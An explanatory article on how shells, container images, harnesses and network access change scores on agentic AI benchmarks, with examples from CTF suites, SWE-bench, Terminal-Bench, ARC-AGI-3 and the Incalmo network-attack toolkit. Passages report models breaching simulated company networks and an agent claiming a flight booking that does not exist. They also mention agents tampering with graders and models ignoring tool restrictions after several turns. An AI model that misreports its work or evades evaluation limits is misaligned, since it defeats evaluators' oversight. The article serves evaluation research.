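# Tool access in agentic capability benchmarks: how a shell, a container image or a package registry changes the score

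## How a benchmark run with tools works

An agentic benchmark is a set of tasks that a language model attempts by working on a computer. The evaluator supplies a goal, usually some files, and a way to run commands, and at the end a program checks whether the model reached the goal. Tool access consists of the actions the model can take, the software already on the machine, and whatever the model can fetch over a network. The score therefore depends partly on the machine, which was not true of older language model benchmarks.

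Those older benchmarks mostly consist of questions. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, are multiple-choice exams. The model answers each question with a letter, and a script compares the letter with an answer key. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide Anthropic published in January 2026, calls this a single-turn evaluation. Nothing installed on the computer running the model can help it answer, so an evaluator who moved the exam to another machine would expect the same score, apart from random variation.

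Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define agent evaluations by the use of tools in a multi-turn feedback loop, and give debugging and the search for security holes as examples. Such evaluations are useful because they get closer to what a model can do. In *NYU CTF Bench*, Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) argue that security exercises are a more robust test than multiple choice because the solver needs procedural knowledge. These evaluations also take more work to set up, since someone has to build the computer environment the model uses.

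### One run, from task text to grade

Suppose a task author writes a short Python script, `encrypt.py`, that encrypts a one-line message with AES, a standard cipher, using a key computed from a four-digit PIN. The message contains the string `flag{heron-at-dusk}`. The author runs the script once, saves the result as `note.enc`, and deletes the message and the PIN. In the task text, the author explains that `encrypt.py` produced `note.enc` and asks the model to recover the message and submit the flag, which starts with `flag{`.

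This is a very small capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a security exercise in which the solver has to find a hidden string called the flag. People have held CTF competitions since 1993. The format suits automatic testing because a program can check the answer by comparing two strings.

Before the model receives anything, the evaluator prepares the environment, which is the computer the agent will act on, including its files, installed software, network access and limits. In most agentic benchmarks this is a container, an isolated working space that behaves much like a separate Linux machine. Containers start from a container image, a stored file system, so every attempt can begin from an identical copy. Evaluators usually do this with Docker. For the encrypted-file task, the image holds Linux, Python and the two files.

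The model takes in and produces only text, so it needs a program to carry out its actions in the container. This program is called the harness, or often the "scaffold". It builds the prompt from the task text and a description of the available actions, extracts the action from the model's output, runs it, and returns the result. A tool is any means of action that the harness or the environment offers the model, from a command line to a single installed program. The most general tool is the shell, a command-line interface through which the agent can run any program on the machine.

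In one possible run, the model's first output contains a shell command that lists the files and prints `encrypt.py`. The harness runs the command in the container and returns the text of the script. Only 10,000 PINs are possible, so the model's second output is a program that tries each one and looks for `flag{` in the decrypted text. The program crashes at once with an error saying that Python has no module named `Crypto`. `encrypt.py` needs this library, but the task author forgot to put it in the image. The harness returns the error message to the model as it would any other output.

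The model's third action is `pip install pycryptodome`. Pip, Python's installer, contacts PyPI, a package registry, which is a server that lets machines install software packages by name. The download works, the search program runs again, and a second or so later the flag appears in its output. The model submits the flag and the harness ends the run. A grader then checks that the submission matches the stored string. It does, so the task counts as solved.

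Every step in that run is a turn of the same loop, and the loop is what makes a language model an agent: it issues actions and reads their results until it stops or runs out of budget. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, write one turn as three operations:

$$r_t, a_t = \mathrm{Act}(m_t)$$

$$s_t, o_t = \mathrm{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

$$m_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is the memory, the text that the model receives at step $t$; $r_t$ is the model's response, and $a_t$ is the action in that response; $s_t$ is the state of the environment, and $o_t$ is the observation, the output that comes back. The first line describes what the model does, and the second describes what the machine does. If $a_t$ is the same search program on two computers, it returns the flag on the one that has the library and an error on the one that doesn't. From then on the two runs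 have different memories and will probably diverge.

Harnesses differ in how they handle the third line. The agent that Zhang and colleagues built keeps the initial prompt and only the last three responses and observations. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a prompt that grows with the conversation, according to the company's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. That prompt can exhaust the context window, the most text the model can handle in one call. Output takes up room in both designs. If the search program had printed a line for every wrong PIN, the harness would have had to cut thousands of useless lines or let them displace other text.

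If the model never finds the flag, the run has to end some other way. Some harnesses include an action for giving up. Otherwise the run ends when it reaches a limit, which is 15 steps in the main Cybench experiments and eight hours per task in version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

A run leaves behind a transcript and the final state of the environment. The transcript is the full record of the agent's messages, actions and their results. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may write that it has booked the flight when the database holds no reservation. Graders for software tasks therefore check the final state, typically by running tests on the files the agent leaves behind. Terminal-Bench 3.0 copies those files to a second container and grades them there, which prevents many kinds of tampering by the agent. Cybench's grader checks command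 output as well as the submitted answer, so it would have counted the encrypted-file task as solved as soon as the flag appeared in the output.

The solve rate is the share of tasks, or of attempts, that the grader marks as solved. The two can differ because model output varies from run to run. If the agent recovers the message in three attempts out of five, its solve rate by attempts is 60%. Shao and colleagues give a model five attempts at each challenge and count it as solved if any one succeeds, so the same record would earn full credit. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, from pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. For an agent with a 60% chance on each independent attempt, pass@5 is $1 - 0.4^5$, or about 99%, and pass^5 is $0.6^5$, or about 8%.

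### Three layers of tool access

The run in the invented example worked because the model had a shell, the image contained Python, and pip could reach PyPI over the network. Evaluators control each of these separately.

The harness determines which actions the model can take. If it had only let the model read files and submit an answer, the model could still have read `encrypt.py` and seen exactly what to do, but it would have had to carry out AES decryption in its own written output, up to 10,000 times. Harnesses vary a good deal. Terminus, the neutral test agent that came with the first release of Terminal-Bench, has a single terminal pane into which the model sends keystrokes; its designers kept it that simple to avoid favouring one model over another. Shao and colleagues offer a shell command action plus separate actions for creating a file, disassembling or decompiling a program (turning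 machine code back into something readable), checking a flag and giving up. They leave out the decompiler for categories such as web security, where it would only be a distraction. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, one line of code can be enough to list the available tools. The example CTF in its documentation lists a bash shell and a to-do list.

A shell can run any program on the machine, so what the agent can do at first depends on which programs the image contains. The Ubuntu Linux image in NYU CTF Bench includes compilers, Python, the network utilities curl and netcat, the binary analysis program radare2, the mathematics system SageMath, and pwntools, a Python library for writing exploits. Cybench starts every task from the same image of Kali Linux, which is designed for security testing. In the encrypted-file task, the agent would have avoided a crash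 and an installation if the image had included one more package. The harness can apparently provide software too, because the decompile action in NYU CTF Bench relies on a program, Ghidra, that is not on the published list of the container's software and so would not be available through the shell alone.

Network access determines what software the agent can add. Without it, `pip install` fails, but the agent could still solve the invented task by calling `openssl`, an encryption program present on many Linux machines, or by writing AES from scratch in Python. Either route takes extra steps and gives the model more chances to make a mistake. An allow-list gives the agent partial access by blocking every network address not on the list. It could, for example, admit only PyPI. Agents in Terminal-Bench 3.0 have full internet access but are instructed not to look for solutions or hints to the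 specific task.

"Network access" can also mean just a connection to a server that is part of the task. Many security tasks include a server for the agent to attack. Cybench runs these servers in separate containers on a shared Docker network. In one of its tasks, the agent's local copy of the server files contains a dummy flag, and the real flag is only on the server. An agent needs that connection even when the evaluator has blocked all access outside the Docker network.

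Software in a container image stays as it was when the image was built, while package registries and websites change. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that some tasks in version 2.0, which had fixed images and an open internet connection, broke because things outside the images had changed.

A program missing from one layer may still be available through another. Shao and colleagues print excerpts from a run on an Android challenge in which the model needed the `jar` command, but the container lacked it. According to the prompt, the model could install software through Ubuntu's package manager with administrator rights. The model installed a Java development kit, then wrote, compiled and ran a small Java program that called the method containing the flag. The tool set of a run is therefore everything the agent can use, including what it can install or reach over the network. An evaluator who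 wants to see how a model manages without a particular program has to keep it out at all three layers.

### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence on tool access comes from four families of tasks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which Zhang and colleagues took from four professional-level competitions held from 2022 to 2024. The first human team to solve each task took between two minutes and nearly 25 hours, and these times provide a measure of difficulty that does not depend on any model.

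NYU CTF Bench is larger, with 200 challenges from the competitions New York University ran between 2017 and 2023. They fall into six categories: cryptography, forensics, exploitation of compiled programs, reverse engineering, web security and miscellaneous.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. The solver receives a report and the project's code and has to produce a patch, a file of changes to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs the relevant tests, at least one of which failed before the original human fix and passed after it. In the first experiments, a retrieval program chose files to show the model, and the model wrote its patch in one go, without an agent loop. The same tasks can therefore serve as a single-turn test or an agentic one, depending on the harness. SWE-bench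 Lite is a subset of 300 more self-contained tasks. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team later produced SWE-bench Verified in response to problems that *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists as overly specific tests, vague descriptions and environments that were hard to set up.

Terminal-Bench covers command-line work more broadly, including building the Linux kernel from source and training a machine-learning model. Each task has an instruction, a container environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists five versions between May 2025 and August 2026: 1.0 with 80 tasks, 2.0 and 2.1 with 89, 3.0 with 74, and 4.0 with 66. With 4.0, the maintainers adopted a rule that the first digit goes up whenever they change the tasks, the tools or the resources of the agent's environment, and evaluators then have to rerun their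 agents.

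## Why the designer must decide which tools to allow

The encrypted-file task has no neutral version, because anyone who runs it must choose a tool set, and that choice changes what the task tests. If the evaluator adds the missing library to the image, the model mainly has to see that it can try every PIN. If the model has to install the library itself, the task also tests whether it can repair its environment. With neither a network connection nor `openssl`, most of the difficulty lies in writing AES from memory. The evaluator could also put a ready-made PIN cracker in the image, which would leave the model little to do beyond reading the instructions.

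Evaluators who don't deliberately decide which tools to allow end up deciding by accident. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its staff found no clear preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation, so they discovered the difference only by reading transcripts the other evaluators had posted.

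### What the score is for

The draft guidance announced in CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* puts defining the objective before running anything. An agent evaluation usually has one of three objectives, and each calls for a different tool set.

One purpose of a benchmark is to find out what a model can do with minimal help. This suits comparisons between models and measurements of progress over time, where the evaluator wants success to reflect the model and not the people who equipped it. For this purpose, the right tool set is the smallest one that leaves the tasks solvable, and it should be the same for every model.

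Risk assessment usually aims instead to find the most a model can do when well equipped. People who want to misuse a model will pick their own tools, so the evaluator should supply whatever they could plausibly obtain or build, along with a harness that suits the model. CAISI calls this maximum the "ceiling" of a model's capabilities, and considers full internet access the most realistic condition for measuring it on some tasks.

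The remaining objective is to learn how the model performs in deployment. For this, the evaluator should copy the product's harness and the permissions its users grant, which may allow only a few tools. A bank that blocks public package registries, for example, should test agents with the registries blocked.

These objectives can produce very different scores for the same model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a few legal actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its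 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in ARC Prize's own harness and 38.3% with two settings that OpenAI uses in its products. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report 95.35% for the same model. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves.

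The 13.3% roughly describes Sol with minimal help, the 38.3% Sol as deployed, and the 95.35% Sol when well equipped. The last figure is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to rerun each game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Even so, the 13.3% greatly understates what Sol could do in an unfamiliar game.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a ceiling as a forecast of everyday performance. Someone who opens ChatGPT doesn't get the harness that Zeng and colleagues built. Models with high scores can also fall short at real work for reasons unrelated to tools. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index.

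Scores from deployed products are poor evidence about which model is better. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list nine Terminal-Bench leaderboard entries that all use Claude Opus 4.6, with success rates from 58.0% to 79.8% depending on the harness. A weaker model in the best harness could easily finish above a stronger model in the worst. Gorinova and colleagues conclude that anyone comparing two such scores is comparing two systems, each made up of a model and its harness.

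### Too few tools and too many

Suppose $\mathcal{A}$ is the collection of tool sets that a determined user could put together, and $s(T)$ is the model's expected solve rate with tool set $T$. A risk assessor wants to know

$$s^* = \max_{T \in \mathcal{A}} s(T)$$

An evaluation with one tool set from $\mathcal{A}$ gives only a lower bound on $s^*$, since $s(T) \le s^*$. The evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether that bound is close or useless. A low score could come from a model that lacks the skill or from a capable model whose container lacked a package it needed.

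When a benchmark result informs a safety decision, giving the agent too few tools is more dangerous than giving it too many. Suppose a developer plans to release a model without extra safeguards if it solves fewer than a tenth of a set of hacking tasks. If the model scores below that threshold because it can't install a common library, the developer will release it, and an attacker who installs the library on an ordinary laptop will have a better-equipped agent than the evaluator did.

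Instructions can have the same effect as missing software. CAISI used to tell agents in CVE-Bench, a benchmark about exploiting known software vulnerabilities, not to look up "any additional information" about the vulnerability. Read literally, this ruled out downloading the target's source code, which CAISI considered reasonable and human vulnerability researchers often do. CAISI now tells agents that they may inspect the source code but may not look up detailed analyses or exploits. An agent that obeyed the old rule may have scored lower than an equally skilled agent that ignored it.

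Giving an agent too much can make its success worthless as evidence. Most obviously, the agent may be able to look up a published answer, but a tool may also already contain the skill being tested. The Decoder reports in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* that, in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game using a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness's builders had evidently worked out much of the familiar game themselves.

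Letting a model write its own tools can change what a benchmark measures. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes runs in which Astra could execute code through a research harness called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a navigation program, extended it to handle combat and then moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions. It still had to discover the rules, which is most of what the game is meant to test. But it could use code to plan routes, while the people who set the human baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

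Whether a tool is excessive depends on the evaluation's purpose. CAISI saw agents use FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers, in cryptography challenges, and counted this as legitimate. That seems right for measuring what an attacker could do, but it would be wrong for testing whether the model could find a factoring method by itself.

### The same minimal tools for everyone

A designer might hope to avoid these judgements by giving every model the same few tools, which is the simplest rule. ARC Prize has made the best case for it. Its Standard harness gives models from every provider the same minimal interface, so that differences in score should come from the models. Under its testing policy, models get no code execution or web search by default, and ARC Prize declares any exception. It also tries to test people and models by the same procedure. Its underlying argument is that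 a truly general intelligence should be able to solve the benchmark's games without special equipment, as people do.

A harness can suit one model much better than another. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning as part of the conversation. When OpenAI examined Sol's runs in July 2026, it found that ARC Prize's harness discarded this reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

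There was even some doubt that the conditions were identical. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. OpenAI has an interest in this argument, but François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of it, saying that general-purpose settings available to every customer were fair to use.

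Minimal tools are still a sensible default for tracking progress, as long as the evaluator checks for this kind of mismatch. They are a bad choice for risk assessment, because $s(T)$ may be far below $s^*$.

### Everything for everyone

The opposite rule is to offer every available tool and let the model choose which to use. The best argument for it is that evaluators are bad at predicting what a model will need. Someone listing tools for a maze game would probably not have thought of a patrol simulator, but Astra built one when it could run code. Every restriction is a guess about which tools don't matter, and in a safety evaluation a wrong guess hides what the model can do. Offering every tool also better reflects the situation of an attacker, who isn't limited to an approved list.

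In practice, though, there is no clear limit to what "everything" includes. Unrestricted internet access gives the agent access to walkthroughs of the benchmark's own tasks, and if it finds one, its score is no longer a lower bound on what it could do with a new problem. CAISI's compromise differs by field. It runs coding evaluations fully offline but allows package installation and access to approved domains in cybersecurity evaluations.

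Providing many tools also doesn't guarantee a good measurement of the most a model can do. Sol's score nearly tripled when OpenAI changed how the harness handled memory, without adding any tools. Extra tools can also hinder a model, which is why Shao and colleagues withheld the decompiler from web security tasks. An evaluator who follows this rule can therefore make both errors in one run, by letting the model search for the answers and by choosing a harness that keeps it from using its abilities.

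### Each developer's own best setup

If a common harness fits some models badly, the evaluator could let each developer choose its own. Developers know how they trained their models and what their customers use, so this option is attractive for measuring both performance in deployment and the best performance a model can reach.

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on the setup. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models (ARC Prize, *Results*). It scored 70.3% in the standard setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

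The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, the model has to decide what to write in its visible notes, which it carries through the game. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets long, this harness summarises the earlier part (compaction) instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize mentions no extra tools in either harness. In Cybench's notation, only the Update step differs.

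ARC Prize published a more detailed comparison for the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September, with the score and the cost of the run (here to the nearest thousand dollars) at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
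| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The amount of reasoning changed the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but hardly mattered with the adapter. One explanation is that a model that loses its earlier thinking needs to reason at length before each move to make up for it, although this doesn't explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. The adapter was also cheaper at every reasoning level.

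The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's results table, Fable scores 97.72% but ranks behind Astra. The table's scores for the leading models appear to come from adapted setups, since its 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon matches the 97.5% that Faisal attributes to a provider adapter. Argon scored only 49.8% in the standard setup.

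The main objection to this rule is that it can turn a test of models into a contest between harness engineers. The Duke result is an extreme case. Chollet responds by excluding harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, and allowing general settings that were available to all customers and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledges that using different settings for different providers makes the comparison uneven, but accepts this if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. This distinction is workable for memory settings, but it will be harder to apply to a coding harness that a company has spent a year improving on tasks much like those in the benchmark.

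A developer's own setup may not be the best one for its model. Gorinova and colleagues list nine Terminal-Bench entries for Claude Opus 4.6, and the lowest score comes from Claude Code, the harness made by Anthropic, which also makes the model. Terminus 2, the harness from the benchmark's team, did better, with 62.9%. A company that wants to top a leaderboard will look hard for a strong setup, but it has much less reason to do so if a high score would oblige it to delay a release. An outside evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities should therefore treat the developer's setup as one candidate and try to beat it.

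Adapted scores are also easy to misread when they appear without an explanation of the harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure in its opening paragraph without naming a harness. ARC Prize's results table lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September in the same column, although the July figure comes from the official harness and the September one from the adapter. The 92-point difference over eight weeks therefore reflects a change of harness as well as a change of model. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, a gain of about 55 points, assuming that ARC Prize did not change that harness in between. More than half of the increase thus remains when the harness is the same, so the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's effect.

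ARC Prize now reports separately labeled results from both harnesses, so readers can pick the figure that fits their question. A risk assessor can also run several strong setups and use the highest valid score as the best available lower bound on $s^*$. The extra runs are expensive, though. Testing GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at maximum reasoning effort cost about $43,000.

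## Shells, code interpreters and purpose-built tools

The most basic tool an evaluator can give a model is a way to run code. *Measuring LLM Tool-Use Efficiency in Cryptographic Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Iordache, 2026) tests how much this helps on cryptography CTF tasks. It is a small bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, but it compares the same models on the same tasks with and without code execution.

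### From text to running code

Iordache chose 15 tasks from the AICrypto benchmark and gave them to Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1, one built for speed and one for longer reasoning. In the text-only condition, the agent could read the task's files but had to work out the answer in text. In the next condition, it could also run Python with the standard library, the modules that come with the language. A later section covers a further condition that allowed package installation. Each model had three attempts at each task in each condition, with at most 300 seconds and 25 turns per attempt.

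Python raised the solve rate from 5.2% to 43.0% of attempts. The gain varied a great deal between kinds of task. The counts below follow from the percentages in the thesis:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Solved attempts, text only | Solved attempts, Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 7 | 0 of 63 | 36 of 63 |
| Homemade cipher | 1 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Lattice problems | 2 | 2 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Classic ciphers | 2 | 5 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
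| Stream ciphers and hashes | 3 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| All | 15 | 7 of 135 | 58 of 135 |

RSA, a widely used public-key cipher, shows most clearly why code helps. Decrypting a message with an ordinary 2,048-bit key means raising a number of about 617 digits to an enormous power and taking the remainder after division by another number of that length. Python has a built-in function for this and needs a fraction of a second. A model working in text would have to write out thousands of long multiplications, and a single wrong digit would spoil the answer. If it gets each digit right with probability $p$, errors are independent, and the working takes $n$ digits, the chance of a correct result is $p^n$. With 99.9% accuracy and only 10,000 digits, that is

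$$0.999^{10000} \approx 0.000045$$

or about one in 22,000. A real RSA calculation takes far more digits than that.

An agent can also discover its mistakes by running code. In the encrypted-file task, the agent learned from an error message that a library was missing, and it would have learned just as quickly that a PIN was wrong. An agent that can only write text can check its work only against more of its own writing. Iordache found that agents in text-only attempts often got stuck rereading the same files until time ran out.

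Finally, a running Python session stores intermediate results. The agent can compute a large matrix in one turn and use it in the next without copying out every entry. Iordache describes the session as an external memory and suggests that this explains the improvement on lattice problems, which involve a lot of matrix arithmetic. But the experiment introduced exact computation, feedback and storage together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

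Code made no difference when the model didn't need it or couldn't use it to make progress. Haiku solved one of the classic ciphers, which mainly require recognising a pattern, in all three text-only attempts. Iordache treats the drop on classic ciphers as a downside of having tools, but the drop is one attempt out of 18 and could easily be chance. On stream ciphers and hashes, no attempt succeeded in any condition. Longer reasoning didn't replace code. Each version of Grok succeeded in two of 45 text-only attempts, while with Python the fast version succeeded in 18 and the reasoning version in 22.

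The overall gain of 38 percentage points probably overstates how much code helps with cryptography tasks in general, because Iordache deliberately picked tasks on which tools were likely to help. The gain also rests on only 15 tasks. Three models attempted each task three times, giving 135 results per condition, but attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. At least one attempt succeeded on two of the tasks in text alone and on nine with Python.

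Of the 77 failed attempts with Python, 75 ran out of time, so a longer limit might have raised the 43% success rate. But successful attempts took only 69 seconds on average, which suggests that most of the failures weren't close to succeeding.

Iordache also restricted the tools by instruction rather than by removing them from the machine. Each condition had its own system prompt, and the harness reminded text-only agents at every turn to use only their own thinking, because the models tended to ignore a single instruction after five to ten turns. If some agents ran code anyway, the text-only score is too high and the true gain is larger than 38 points. An agent that broke the rules in the Python condition, for example by installing a package, would have inflated the measured gain. An evaluator can avoid both problems by leaving the interpreter out of the text-only harness and blocking the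 network in the Python condition.

### Kinds of shell

The design of the interface still matters once a model can run code. In their survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) credit the agent SWE-agent with the first experimental demonstration of this. Its designers substantially improved SWE-bench scores by changing how the model interacted with the computer, without changing the model.

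Most agentic benchmarks offer a shell, but that word covers several interfaces. In the simplest, the harness runs one command, waits for it to finish and returns the output. Each command starts in a new process, so files persist between turns but directory changes and variables don't. The agent also can't respond when a program prompts for input. It can often work around this by writing a script that supplies the responses, but then it has to anticipate the prompts.

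A persistent session keeps one shell process alive for the whole run. Commands share a working directory and variables, and a program started in the background keeps running while the agent does something else. A code interpreter such as the one in the Delft study similarly keeps Python data available between calls. The session can jam if a program hangs or waits for input, because the agent's next command may go to that program instead of the shell. The harness therefore needs a way to interrupt or restart the session.

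A full terminal gives the agent the equivalent of a screen and keyboard, usually through a pseudoterminal, which is software that makes programs behave as if a person were typing. The agent can use debuggers, text editors, menus and remote logins, and can press Ctrl+C to stop a program. It can also make more mistakes, because it has to press Enter and judge from the screen whether a program has finished.

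Zhang and colleagues compared some of these designs on Cybench's 40 tasks in 2024, using Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o. Both models are long out of date, so the scores are of historical interest only. In the standard harness, the model wrote a reflection, a plan and a log of past commands before each command. Each model solved seven tasks this way, counting the best of three attempts. With a pseudoterminal, Claude solved eight and GPT-4o solved four. With web search added instead, Claude solved eight and GPT-4o solved six.

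The remaining harness had the same shell as the standard one but required only the next command from the model, and the totals fell to six and five. In one task, the flag was split into fragments. GPT-4o found one fragment in the standard harness, noted that it was incomplete and kept looking. In all three attempts with the command-only harness, it submitted the fragment it had.

Differences of one or two tasks could well be chance, but transcripts from the pseudoterminal runs show how a model can fail because of the interface. GPT-4o often omitted the newline character needed to submit a command, so the harness waited 30 seconds and reported no output. In one attempt at a task that involved examining an email attachment, GPT-4o concluded that something was wrong with the terminal. It took eight more turns, out of a limit of 15, to include the newline, and then omitted it again. Most of the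 attempt therefore tested whether the model could submit a command.

Claude reliably included the newline and benefited from the extra control. On Cybench's hardest task, it started a slow search for the task's server, saw that the search was getting nowhere, interrupted it and tried a narrower one that worked. In the standard harness, it couldn't interrupt anything, so two of its commands ran until they timed out after 120 seconds, and it never reached the server. The task required more than reaching the server, and no model solved it.

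### Time limits and long output

A time limit on each command stops programs that would never end, but it can also stop useful work. In the encrypted-file task, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs took a second or so. A six-digit PIN would take 100 times as long, perhaps two or three minutes, and a harness with a 120-second limit could stop the search before it found the answer. An agent that knows about the limit can run the search in the background or split it into parts. If the harness returns only an empty result, the agent may conclude that its method was wrong and abandon it. Evaluators should therefore tell the agent the limit and return a clear message, with any partial output, when a command exceeds it.

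Another problem is long, cluttered output, which Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) think probably makes it harder for a model to keep track of its plan. In one attempt they describe in *Incalmo*, an agent working through a shell ran 108 commands and accumulated about 158,000 characters of text, more than 30,000 of them from a single command that listed file paths.

Harnesses usually truncate output beyond a certain length. This saves space but may remove a line the agent needs. Error messages often come last, so a harness that keeps only the beginning can hide the reason a program failed. A better design keeps the beginning and the end, shows how much is missing, and saves the full text to a file the agent can search. Two harnesses that both offer "a bash shell" can differ in these details, so a capable model may solve a task in one and fail it in the other.

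### Tools that do part of the work

An agent with a shell has to work out every command itself, while a purpose-built tool can take over whole stages of a task and greatly change the agent's score.

Incalmo, a toolkit from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, is the clearest example of a purpose-built tool. It is used to test attacks on simulated company networks, where the agent has to get through several machines to reach its target data or computer. The model chooses among five broad tasks, such as exploring a network or copying data out of it, and conventional programs carry them out, so the model doesn't write low-level commands. The toolkit also keeps a structured record of what the agent has learned about the network. The model can query this record as needed, which keeps most of the detail out of its context window.

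According to Anthropic's summary of the first tests, which used ten networks of 25 to 50 machines, language models with the Incalmo toolkit fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four more. Without Incalmo, only one of the six models tested had any success, stealing a single file. Singer and colleagues later extended the benchmark to 40 networks and ran Claude Sonnet 4 five times on each. It succeeded on 37 networks with Incalmo, but on only three with a shell and a prompt that the researchers had written with a security expert.

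Success here has a lenient definition: obtaining at least one of the important files or machines in at least one of five trials. The toolkit's results are lower by stricter measures, but still far ahead of the shell's. Sonnet 4 with Incalmo succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks, and obtained every target over its five trials on nine. With the shell, it did not succeed in all five trials on any network and never obtained more than 24% of a network's targets.

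Singer and colleagues then removed parts of Incalmo to see which ones mattered, using ten of the networks. When they replaced the five broad tasks with 19 narrower ones, closer to individual commands, none of ten models succeeded on any network. The agent now had more tools, so the advantage of the original five was how much work each one did. This version didn't offer an ordinary shell, however, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do with both the narrow tools and a shell. Removing access to the stored record did less damage, with each model succeeding on one to five fewer networks.

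Singer and colleagues also ran a test on three networks in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 carried out the broad tasks in place of the conventional programs. The attacks failed on all three networks when the model replaced every program, but some combinations succeeded on all three when it replaced only one at a time. A model can apparently handle some of these stages but not yet a whole chain of them, where one failure blocks everything that follows.

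With the complete toolkit, the choice of model made surprisingly little difference. Each of the ten models succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks, and small models with Incalmo outperformed large ones with a shell. This result is useful for assessing the risk of attacks with cheap models, but the toolkit makes models harder to compare because it supplies much of the skill that would otherwise separate them.

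Anthropic later compared two generations of its own models on a simulation of the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit reporting company. Sonnet 3.5, given a shell on Kali Linux, explored its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and stopped before finding the network it was supposed to attack. The same model took the data from all 48 databases when it used Incalmo.

An evaluator who had tried only the shell would have concluded that Sonnet 3.5 couldn't begin such an attack. In Anthropic's interpretation, the model could already plan one but lacked the technical knowledge to carry it out. The toolkit arguably supplied most of the difficult parts, which would make the 48 databases a poor measure of the model. This matters less for a risk assessment, because attackers can use toolkits too, and the researchers have published Incalmo's code. A better reason for caution is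 that they built some of its tools with these scenarios in mind, and Anthropic says Incalmo would need new ones to threaten real networks.

The newer model in the comparison, Sonnet 4.5, completed the Equifax simulation with only the shell and Kali Linux. It identified a well-known vulnerability from 2017 and wrote a working exploit from memory. In *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement of this result and adds that models are improving at such work faster than he expected.

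But Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without the toolkit in only two of five trials on one network, a result compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The model still needed the toolkit to make meaningful progress on five of the nine simulated networks that Anthropic tried. A tool's value measured with one model may therefore not hold for the next.

### What newer models do on harder networks

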